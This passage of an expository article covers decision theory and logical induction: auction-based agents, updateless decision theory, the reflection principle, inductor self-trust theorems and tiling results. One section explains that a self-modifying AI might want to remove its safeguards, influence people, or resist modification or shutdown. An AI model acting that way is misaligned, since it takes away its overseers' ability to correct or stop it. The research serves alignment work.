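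To show that such agents exist, Oesterheld and colleagues construct one with an auction. Every hypothesis has some wealth, and each day it bids the reward it promises or all its wealth, whichever is less. The highest bidder chooses the agent's option, pays its bid and receives the reward. Suppose a hypothesis with a wealth of 1 promises 0.9 for an option that yields only 0.5. It wins with a bid of 0.9 and is left with 0.6. If it wins again with a bid of 0.6, its wealth falls to 0.5, and from then on it can't bid more than the option yields.

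Each hypothesis also receives an allowance, for example 1/(n × i²) for the ith hypothesis on day n. Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without bound over time, so one with little money left can always be tested again eventually. But the daily total across all hypotheses shrinks toward zero, so the allowances don't inflate the agent's estimates in the long run.

The agent needs only slightly more computing time than its hypotheses. If it had the same amount, a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice each day, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1, so the agent would never test that hypothesis.

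The two conditions also imply that if an efficient program can identify an option that is sure to give a reward of at least L, the agent's average reward will be at least L. The same holds for an option whose reward is unpredictable but averages L. For example, suppose the agent can choose either a reward equal to a remote binary digit of pi, which is 0 or 1, or a sure reward of 0.6. If no efficient method predicts such digits better than chance, the agent learns to take the 0.6.

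The agent in the auction can also handle an offer that no logically omniscient agent can. One option pays 0.5, and the other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first and 0 otherwise. An omniscient agent would know its choice, see that the other option was better, and so choose differently from what it knew. The agent in the auction learns that the second option pays 0 whenever it chooses that option, and settles on the first.

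The usual standard for learning from rewards is regret, the gap between the reward an agent got and what the best option would have given. Oesterheld and colleagues reject it because reducing regret can also reduce the reward. In their version of Newcomb's problem, let p be the chance that the agent picks option 1. Option 1 gives a reward of 1/4 + p/2, and option 2 gives p/4 more. An agent that always picks option 1 gets 0.75 and has a regret of 0.25, while one that always picks option 2 has no regret but gets only 0.25.

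The theory is less informative about games between two such agents. They can learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, even though each cares only about the current round. But Oesterheld and colleagues prove that play can settle arbitrarily close to any pattern in which each player does better than it could guarantee for itself, so the criterion doesn't predict which pattern they will reach.

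As with logical induction, the guarantees hold only in the limit, so the criterion permits any choice about a single risky plan. The agent also ignores how today's choice affects later decisions. And it has to test optimistic hypotheses by doing what they recommend. If a hypothesis predicts a large reward for a plan that would destroy the agent, the agent can't learn from the test.

### Choosing a policy in advance

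An agent that compares options using its latest credences would sometimes do better to follow a policy it would have chosen before it learned something. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, Alice draws a high or low card and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability p that it is high. Alice loses p² dollars. With a low card, she would lose nothing by showing it. But if she always shows low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, so she loses $1 whenever she draws a high card, or 50 cents a game on average. If she never shows her card, Bob says 1/2 and she loses 25 cents every game.

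Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory in 2009 to capture this kind of reasoning. On observing o, the agent chooses the act a that maximizes

E(U given that "my response to o is a"),

where U is the payoff and E uses the agent's credences from *before* it observed o. Dai later revised the theory so that the agent chooses its whole policy at once, with a response for every possible observation. Demski and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that has to press a red or green button twice and can't remember its first press. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing otherwise. If it chooses one press at a time and is more than two-thirds sure that the other press is red, it will press red. An agent that chooses a whole policy will press green both times.

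The standard test case is counterfactual mugging. Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $100, but only if you would have paid after heads. Once you have seen heads, paying only loses you $10. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45, so updateless decision theory recommends paying.

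In a counterlogical mugging, Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin. For example, Omega might ask for $10 if the 87,653rd digit is odd and, if it is even, give $100 to any agent that would have paid had it been odd. An agent that hasn't computed the digit has the same reason to adopt a policy of paying as it had with the coin. If the agent then computes the digit and finds that it is odd, the case in which it would have received $100 was never possible. The agent must decide whether to pay $10 because of a credence it held before the computation.

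### How bad an early prior can be

The earlier credence of one half is sensible for a coin, but for a digit of pi, whether the agent should pay depends on which early credence it uses. If its first-day credence in an even digit was 0.05, the policy of paying was worth 0.05 × $100 − 0.95 × $10 = −$4.50, and the agent should refuse. Demski and colleagues call a logical inductor's arbitrary early prices a "terrible" prior, and an agent that was fully updateless about logic would base all its later decisions on them.

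A modified counterfactual mugging shows when an agent should take account of what it has learned. Omega's coin now has an unknown bias, and every bias is equally likely before you see any tosses. You see some practice tosses before the one that counts. Let h be your probability, after the practice tosses, that this toss lands heads.

In Version A, if the last toss is tails, Omega considers only what you would have done after the practice tosses you actually saw. Paying is then worthwhile if

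100(1 − h) − 10h > 0, that is, if h < 10/11.

After n practice tosses that all land heads, h is (n + 1)/(n + 2). You should therefore agree to pay after eight heads in a row, when h is 9/10, and refuse after ten, when it is 11/12.

In Version B, Omega gives you the $100 with a probability equal to your overall chance of paying, taken over all the practice tosses you might have seen. Tails has an overall probability of one half, so if a particular run of practice tosses has probability q, deciding to pay after it gains you $50 × q and costs at most $10 × q. So you should pay no matter what tosses you saw, even a hundred heads.

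The best policy is to use the evidence in Version A, because Omega takes it into account when predicting, and to ignore it in Version B, because Omega ignores it too. The flaw search is even simpler. If nobody rewards or punishes the agent for what it would have done had the search turned out differently, the agent has no reason to act on an older credence instead of its latest one.

Demski and colleagues would like an agent to treat its own computations in the same way, acting as if it had updated on them whenever that benefits it. They don't yet know how to do this. One difficulty is defining what such an agent observes, since a day of thinking changes many credences at once rather than producing one new fact. They propose treating the agent's full list of credences as the observation. But a sentence stating all of a logical inductor's prices on a given day would be far longer than any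 sentence it had priced by then.

### The case against updatelessness

Suppose Omega returns every week and asks for another $10 because of the same odd digit. If the digit had been even, it would have paid $100 every week instead. The calculation that favored paying once favors paying every time. After two years the agent has spent $1,040 for the sake of a case it can prove impossible. Someone willing to pay once for a coin toss may well balk at this.

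A broad prior makes the problem worse. An agent needs one to learn about unfamiliar situations, but such a prior will include some strange possibilities. Suppose the agent starts with 1% credence that it lives in a world whose rulers pay $1 million to anyone with a policy of refusing Omega everywhere. That possibility adds $10,000 to the expected value of refusing, far more than the $45 from paying once. The agent will therefore refuse Omega even after it has established that it lives in a different world, whereas an agent that updated would discard the possibility.

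Defenders of updatelessness reply that their agent does use information, since its policy can include different acts for different discoveries. It ignores a discovery only where its earlier self expected that to lead to a better outcome. This answers the charge that the agent refuses to learn, but it assumes that the earlier self was a good judge. That is plausible when the earlier self was judging the odds of a coin known to be fair, but much less so when it was guessing the result of arithmetic it had not yet done.

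As a compromise, an agent could update on the results of computations but not on observations of the outside world. It would then pay Omega after a coin toss but refuse after computing the digit of pi. It would never have a reason to avoid thinking, and it would not depend on arbitrary early prices. However, it would give up the expected $45 in a counterlogical mugging unless, before computing the digit, it committed to paying. To judge whether that commitment is worthwhile, it would again have to rely on a credence it formed before doing the arithmetic.

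## When can an agent trust its future beliefs and choices?

An agent that lets the flaw search run before it decides leaves the decision to its later self. The calculation that another million steps were worth 2.3 assumed that this later self would interpret the result correctly and pick the better plan. Because of the Löbian obstacle, the agent can't prove in general that its later reasoning will be sound. It can still be highly confident that its later judgment will be good. Since the 1980s, philosophers have debated when such confidence is rational.

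### The reflection principle

In 1984 Bas van Fraassen proposed that a rational person treats her later self as an expert. Let P(A) be her present credence in a claim A, and P′(A) her credence in it at some later time. Van Fraassen's reflection principle is

P(A given that P′(A) = r) = r.

If an agent supposes that she will be 80% sure of rain tomorrow morning, then on that supposition she should be 80% sure of it now.

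The principle implies that her present credence is the average of the credences she might have later, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. The agent with the flaw search meets this condition. Its credence in a flaw is 0.30, and it thinks there is a 0.15 chance that the next million steps will find one. If they do, its credence will rise to 1, and if they don't, it will fall to 0.15/0.85, or about 0.18. The average is 0.15 × 1 + 0.85 × (0.15/0.85) = 0.30. The same holds for anyone who plans to update on evidence by the ordinary rule. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a reasoner who knows that tomorrow's evidence will convince them that Miss Scarlet was the murderer already believes it today.

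Van Fraassen also had a Dutch book argument. Suppose an agent thinks it 50% likely that its credence in a flaw will be 0.8 tomorrow, but thinks a flaw would be only 60% likely in that case. A bookie can do the following:

1. Today the bookie pays the agent 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if there is a flaw. They cancel the sale if the agent's credence tomorrow is not 0.8.
2. The agent bets the bookie 10 cents, at even odds, that its credence tomorrow will be 0.8.
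3. If it is 0.8, the bookie sells the ticket back to the agent for 80 cents.

If the credence is 0.8, the agent loses 20 cents on the ticket and wins 10 cents on the bet, for a net loss of 10 cents. Otherwise, it loses the bet, and its net loss is again 10 cents.

The bookie profits because the agent disagrees with its later self, but such disagreement can be reasonable. In 1991 David Christensen imagined a drug that makes people sure they can fly. Someone about to take it should not conclude that she will be able to fly. Christensen added that a bookie could exploit a husband and wife with different credences in the same way, though neither has to adopt the other's opinion. That same year, William Talbott raised the problem of forgetting. Suppose you know that you ate spaghetti tonight. A year from now you will remember only that you ate spaghetti about one night in ten, so your credence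 that you ate it tonight will be 0.1. That is no reason to doubt it now.

Van Fraassen compared stating a credence to making a promise, since nobody can sincerely promise something while saying they will probably break the promise. This may explain why people shouldn't *plan* to form opinions they don't respect. But a person can foresee that a drug will distort her judgment without endorsing the result. A more plausible principle applies only to later credences that a person expects to reach by learning more, without losing information or the ability to reason.

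An agent that is only computing seems to fit that description. But the averaging argument assumed that the agent could list the possible results and knew what each would lead it to believe, and an agent looking for a proof has no list of the arguments it might find.

### Credences about credences

To apply the reflection principle to itself, an agent must be able to describe its own credences, which makes paradoxes like the liar possible. By Tarski's theorem, a language rich enough for arithmetic can't define truth for its own sentences. Logicians usually respond by defining truth in a stronger language, or by treating some sentences as neither true nor false. *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports that Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász took another approach and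 showed that a language can contain a symbol for its own probabilities.

The symbol can't be perfectly accurate. Suppose an agent's credence in a sentence lies between two numbers if and only if the agent is certain that it does. Let G be the sentence "my credence in G is below 1". If the agent's credence in G is below 1, the agent is certain of that, and so certain of G, which makes its credence 1. If its credence is 1, the agent is certain that its credence is below 1, so it must be below 1. Both cases lead to a contradiction.

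Christiano and his co-authors therefore kept only half of the requirement:

if a < P(A) < b, then P("a < P(A) < b") = 1.

An agent that satisfies this can have a credence of exactly 1 in G. It is certain that this credence is above 0.9, above 0.999 and so on, but also certain that it is below 1. This last belief is false, though the error is smaller than any fraction the agent can name. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a post by one of the co-authors, gives the example "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." The agent's credence in this statement is 0.3, and it is certain that its credence lies between 0.2999 and 0.30001. But it thinks there is about a 30% chance that its credence is very slightly below 0.3 and a 70% chance that it is very slightly above.

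*Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* sketches the proof that such credences exist. The proof matches each coherent assignment of credences with a collection of coherent assignments. An assignment is in the collection if it gives probability 1 to every sentence of the form "the credence in A is between a and b" that is true of the original assignment. Kakutani's theorem, which extends Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to rules that return a set of points instead of a single point, guarantees that some assignment belongs to its own collection. That assignment describes itself correctly.

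The proof doesn't show how to find this assignment, and no program can compute it, because Rosser's version of Gödel's theorem rules out computable credences that are coherent about arithmetic. A coherent reasoner is also certain of the output of every computation that finishes, which is why *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) proposed using approximations to coherent credences.

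The agent also can't be certain that it satisfies the requirement for every sentence, because a contradiction would follow. The later post *reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* shows that the agent can't even give a credence above zero to the claim that it is coherent and satisfies a version of the principle in its own language. *How to express self-referential probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2015) takes a different approach, in which some self-referring sentences have a range of probabilities instead of a single one.

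### What an inductor expects to believe

A logical inductor is computable, and Garrabrant and colleagues proved two theorems relating its current credences to its later ones. In both, an efficient program writes a claim Aₙ on each day n, and a function f picks a later day, such as n + 1, 2n or 10^n. The function can grow very fast, provided a program can compute f(n) in time polynomial in f(n) itself. Here m stands for f(n), Pₙ for the inductor's credences on day n, and Eₙ for its expectations on that day.

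The first theorem is called no expected net update. As n grows,

Pₙ(Aₙ) − Eₙ[Pₘ(Aₙ)] → 0.

The inductor's present credence in each new claim comes to match the credence it expects to have later. It may be sure that its credence will change, but it doesn't expect it to rise or fall on average.

A trader can profit if this fails. Suppose a claim's price is 30 cents, but the inductor's expected price for day m is 40 cents. The trader buys a share for 30 cents and sells, for 40 cents, a promise to pay whatever the price is on day m. It can build this promise from ordinary shares by selling 1/n of a share in each of the sentences "the price on day m is above 0", "above 1/n", "above 2/n" and so on. On day m it sells its share of the claim at the current price, which covers the promise, and keeps 10 cents. If such gaps kept appearing, the trader could repeat this forever while capping its number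 of unsettled promises.

Matching the average is not enough for trust. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.5 in a claim, and tomorrow an irrelevant coin toss will move this to 0.9 or 0.1. The average is still 0.5, but the agent would be foolish to rely on tomorrow's credence. The second theorem, called self-trust, excludes this kind of case. Choose a threshold p and a small margin δ. Let w be 0 if the later credence Pₘ(Aₙ) is at most p, and 1 if it is at least p + δ, rising in a straight line in between. Let T be 1 if Aₙ is true and 0 if it is false. Then

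Eₙ[T × w] ≥ p × Eₙ[w],

apart from an error that shrinks to zero as n grows. Roughly, if the inductor supposes that its later credence in a claim will be above p, then on that supposition it considers the claim at least p likely.

For example, suppose an inductor has a credence of 0.05 in a claim and thinks there is a 0.04 chance that it will later be more than 95% sure of it. It must then have a credence of at least about 0.95 × 0.04 = 0.038 that the claim is true and that it will later be more than 95% sure of it. The agent with the coin toss violates the inequality. With a threshold of 0.8, it would need a credence of at least 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 that the claim is true and that its credence will rise, but it has only 0.25.

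The weight w has to rise gradually because of self-referential claims. Let Aₙ be "my credence in this claim on day m will be below 0.5". If that credence is 0.5 or more, the claim is false, so on that supposition the inductor should give it a credence of 0, not 0.5. But the later credence will be extremely close to 0.5, just as the inductor's credence in the program that consults it stays close to p. With a margin of 0.01, a later credence of 0.50001 has a weight of only 0.001, so the inequality barely constrains the inductor. The inductor can therefore expect to be right when it becomes confident, while also expecting to judge a paradoxical claim like Aₙ better than its later self will.

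An inductor also learns to trust proofs to some extent. It learns not to expect a contradiction within any computable number of steps in any consistent theory whose axioms a program can list, including PA and stronger theories. If an efficient program names an inconsistent theory each day, the inductor learns to distrust each new theory on the day it appears, even if the shortest contradiction is extremely long.

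This gives an agent some of the assurance that proof alone cannot. If a successor had a short proof that the flaw search never halts, but the search did halt at step one trillion, PA would prove a contradiction, and the agent could compute an upper bound on the length of that proof. An inductor that had run long enough would assign almost no probability to such a proof existing.

### Where this trust runs out

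These theorems all describe the long run, so they guarantee nothing to an agent with one plan and one deadline. The self-trust inequality is also uninformative about increasingly unlikely events. If Eₙ[w] shrinks toward zero, the right-hand side does too, and the inequality doesn't limit the relevant ratio. The theorems also assume that the later credences come from the same inductor, so they don't cover the drug and forgetting cases or give an agent any reason to trust itself after someone has tampered with its code.

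The function f must be computable, so the later day can't be "the day my credence has settled for good". Garrabrant (2016), in *Logical Inductors that trust their limits*, shows how an inductor can fail to trust its final credences. The example is an inductor that sets all its prices to 0 forever if it ever discovers that PA is inconsistent. PA is consistent, so this never happens, and the price of a simple tautology approaches 1. But the inductor can't rule out that PA is inconsistent, in which case the final price would be 0. If its credence in the consistency of PA settles at 0.9, it will be practically certain of the tautology while expecting its final credence in the tautology to be 0.9. Garrabrant asked whether some other inductor avoids this. A reader proposed a construction but then found a false step in the proof.

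Accurate beliefs about one's own credences don't guarantee good choices either. In the comments on "Reflection in Probabilistic Logic", a reader described a version of the five-and-ten problem. Let G be the sentence "my credence in G is below 0.1". Option A pays 10 if G is false and nothing if it is true, while option B pays 5. The agent's credence in G is 0.1, so option A should be worth 9. But if the agent is almost certain that it won't take option A, it can satisfy the 2013 requirement and still consider G more than 50% likely conditional on taking A. Option A then looks worse than B, so the agent takes B.

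### Letting someone else decide

If an agent trusts its later self's beliefs, it has reason to trust that self's choices too, provided the later self will use those beliefs to pursue the same goals. The philosopher Kevin Dorst and colleagues worked out this connection in *Deference Done Better*. They say that you totally trust an expert if, for every quantity and every threshold t, your estimate is at least t when you suppose that hers is at least t, and at most t when you suppose that hers is at most t.

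Total trust is weaker than the reflection principle. *Local Trust*, a post based on this work, illustrates the difference with a weather forecaster named Alice:

| Alice's credence in rain | How often she has it | How often it then rains |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1/15 | 100% |
| 75% | 1/3 | 70% |
| 25% | 2/5 | 25% |
| 0% | 1/5 | 0% |

Before you hear a forecaster's prediction, your credence in rain is 0.40. If you learn only that she is at least 75% sure of rain, your credence rises to 0.75, as total trust requires. If you learn that she is exactly 75% sure, it rises only to 0.70, which violates the reflection principle.

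Now suppose someone offers you a bet that wins $3 if it rains and loses $8 if it doesn't. With a credence of 0.40, you would turn it down. Alice would accept whenever she is 75% or 100% sure of rain. The bet is worth $3 when she is certain, but loses $0.30 on average when she is 75% sure. Letting her decide is worth 1/15 × $3 − 1/3 × $0.30 = $0.10, compared with $0 for turning the bet down. Hearing her forecast and accepting only when she is certain would be worth $0.20. Total trust guarantees that letting her decide is never worse than deciding without her forecast, whatever the stakes, and that you expect her estimates to be at least as accurate as yours on any reasonable measure.

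So an agent can sensibly leave a decision to its later self without expecting to agree with it exactly. The self-trust theorem has the same form as total trust. It covers the "at least t" half directly, and the "at most t" half when applied to each claim's negation. But it applies only to credences in efficiently generated claims, and it doesn't guarantee that the later self will act sensibly on those credences.

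### Handing over the next few choices

One restricted result concerns an agent that uses a logical inductor to choose between two acts each day. A known formula computes a payoff from the agent's infinite sequence of acts, giving later acts less and less weight. The agent estimates the payoff of each act with the inductor and takes the act with the higher estimate. The result rescales the payoff each day so that the amount at stake doesn't shrink to zero.

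Suppose the agent could let a rival program make its next k choices. For any fixed k and any efficient rival that doesn't consult the inductor's prices, the expected gain from switching approaches zero or becomes negative. The proof is by induction on k. For one choice, the result holds because the agent already takes the act it considers best. For k choices, if the rival made today's choice, tomorrow's agent would rather make the remaining k − 1 itself. Today's agent agrees, because its expectations match those it thinks it will have tomorrow.

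The proof assumes that the agent expects as much reward from "whatever act I choose" as from the particular act it considers best, even if the rival made some of the recent choices. This assumption can fail in a hostile environment that predicts the agent's act and gives a reward of 0 for that act and 1 for the other. The agent then expects 0 from whatever it chooses but 1/2 from each particular act, which gives it a reason to rewrite itself.

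There are several obstacles to a more general theorem:

- The rival must be simple enough for the agent to work out its choices in advance. The proof doesn't cover a successor as complex as the agent itself.
- The formula specifies a payoff even for acts the agent never takes, which avoids the five-and-ten problem. But it can't represent predictors, so the agent would take both prizes in Newcomb's problem. Without the formula, the agent would have to rely on unstable credences about sequences of acts that it is almost certain not to perform.
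- The traders need a record of the agent's past acts, because otherwise they may be unable to identify the sentence that describes its actual situation. If the agent forgets some of those acts, the later self's opinion is no longer a reliable guide for the present one.
- The number of choices k can't grow over time. Imagine an island that keeps getting farther away, so that a swimmer needs more strokes each day to reach it. If she has a separate 1% doubt that she will keep going at each of 100 stages, she is only about 37% sure of arriving. She may stay ashore even though she believes that anyone who kept swimming would reach the island.

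The agent also gets no feedback about rewrites it never makes, so it can't correct a mistaken belief that one would be harmful or beneficial.

### Leaving a later self alone

Demski and colleagues define trust relative to a set of possible modifications. An agent trusts a later self if, given the chance, it would not prefer to make any of these modifications to that self. A property tiles if an agent that has it trusts its later selves in this sense, even when the modifications could remove the property.

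They think the question matters for AI systems that can change their own code. Even if a system starts out avoiding catastrophic harm to people, its designers need to know that it won't want to remove its safeguards, either directly or by influencing people. The same definition of trust can apply between humans and machines. People deciding whether to trust an AI system can ask if they would want to change how it makes decisions. A system that trusts people doesn't want to interfere with their decisions, including decisions to modify it or shut it down.

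The easiest theorem in *Understanding Trust* is about an agent that uses updateless decision theory to choose its whole policy in advance. If the agent is rewarded only for its outward behavior, a policy of rewriting itself is worth no more than one that produces the same behavior without the rewrite. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent has no later decision to trust. They want a theorem that respects what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the Vingean principle, that an agent should be able to trust a successor by reasoning about how it makes choices, without predicting the choices themselves.

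Their third theorem comes closer. It covers an agent that chooses its response to each observation separately, using the expected payoffs it had before making any observations. The theorem has five assumptions:

- Limited self-modification: rewriting changes the agent's response to just one other observation, and can't force a further rewrite.
- Fairness: rewriting is worth the same as a harmless act that looks identical, given that the later self was going to make the forced choice anyway.
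- Faith in maximization: the agent considers all combinations of a present act and a later response. It expects at least as much from "my later self gives whatever response belongs to the best combination" as from the best particular combination it can name.
- Coordination: the agent is certain that the later response that looks best by itself also belongs to the best combination.
- Knowledge of the procedure: the agent is certain that its later self will pick the response with the highest expected payoff, though it need not know which response that is.

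The proof compares a rewrite with the best act that leaves the later self alone:

1. By fairness, the rewrite is worth the same as the harmless look-alike together with the forced response.
2. That combination is worth no more than the best combination of a harmless act and a later response.
3. By faith in maximization, the best combination is worth no more than the best harmless act together with "my later self gives whatever response belongs to the best combination".
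4. By coordination and knowledge of the procedure, the later self will give that response without a rewrite.
5. So the rewrite is worth no more than the best harmless act.

Suppose the agent can commit today to what it will do if the flaw search finds no flaw in its next million steps. Committing to drop the plan gives an expected payoff of 2, and committing to carry it out gives 4.3. The theorem implies that leaving the choice open is at least as good as either commitment.

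This can fail if the agent isn't sure what its own maximization will return. Suppose it has a credence of 0.2 that its later self will calculate that dropping the plan is best. Leaving the choice open has an expected value of 0.8 × 4.3 + 0.2 × 2, or about 3.8, so the agent would rather fix the answer now. Faith in maximization rules out such doubts because it requires the agent to expect at least 4.3 from a choice it has not yet worked out.

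Demski and colleagues criticize this assumption themselves. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and consider it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. They also point out that the agent must form expectations about its own expectations. The 2013 system could handle these without contradiction, but no program can compute it.

The limit on rewriting is also severe. They think a better theorem could relax it but not remove it for agents that learn from experience, because a permanent change affects infinitely many later choices and the agent will never have seen all the consequences.

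### Trust without omniscience

Demski and colleagues want to replace the omniscient agent in their theorem with one that uses logical induction. They ran into two difficulties from the previous section. An inductor's early credences are a terrible prior, and a sentence listing all its credences on some day is much longer than any sentence it has priced by then. To address the second, they adopt an unpublished idea from Sam Eisenstat, who adds rules for credences in sentences too long for the inductor to have priced. With these rules, each day's change in credences counts as an ordinary Bayesian update, which gives the agent something to treat as an observation.

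The agent also needs sensible credences about what would follow from each response it might make, and the sentences describing those responses can be very long. Martín Soto suggested one constraint, that an agent's confidence in "every number has this property" should carry over to the claim about any particular number, however long the sentence that names it. Another constraint is that the expected value of a sum should equal the sum of the expected values. Demski and colleagues conjecture that some version of these conditions would lead to a more realistic tiling theorem, but they have not proved one. Earlier, in 2023, Demski and Soto developed a version of updateless decision theory for inductors, but it was not very good and they did not produce a tiling theorem.

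In 2026 Demski and Anson Berns began working on a different approach, which extends total trust to logical inductors. One inductor can represent people whose scientific and moral views improve over time, and another can represent an AI system that also improves. Demski and Berns ask when the first inductor has good reason to let the second make decisions. Demski looked mainly for proposals that meet the standard, while Berns looked mainly for proofs that other proposals fail it.

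They worked largely by talking with AI models, and had Claude check the arguments in Lean. They released their notes and transcripts before vetting them. Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement it checks, but that statement may not match the accompanying text. Demski had not yet read the formal statements, but had already found several large gaps between the text and what Lean had verified.

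The model also leaves out much of what makes trust difficult. Its agents take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and don't choose policies in advance. It doesn't cover self-fulfilling predictions, such as a forecast that comes true because people trust the forecaster and act on it. It addresses only whether people set the right goals for an AI system, not whether training would lead the system to adopt them.
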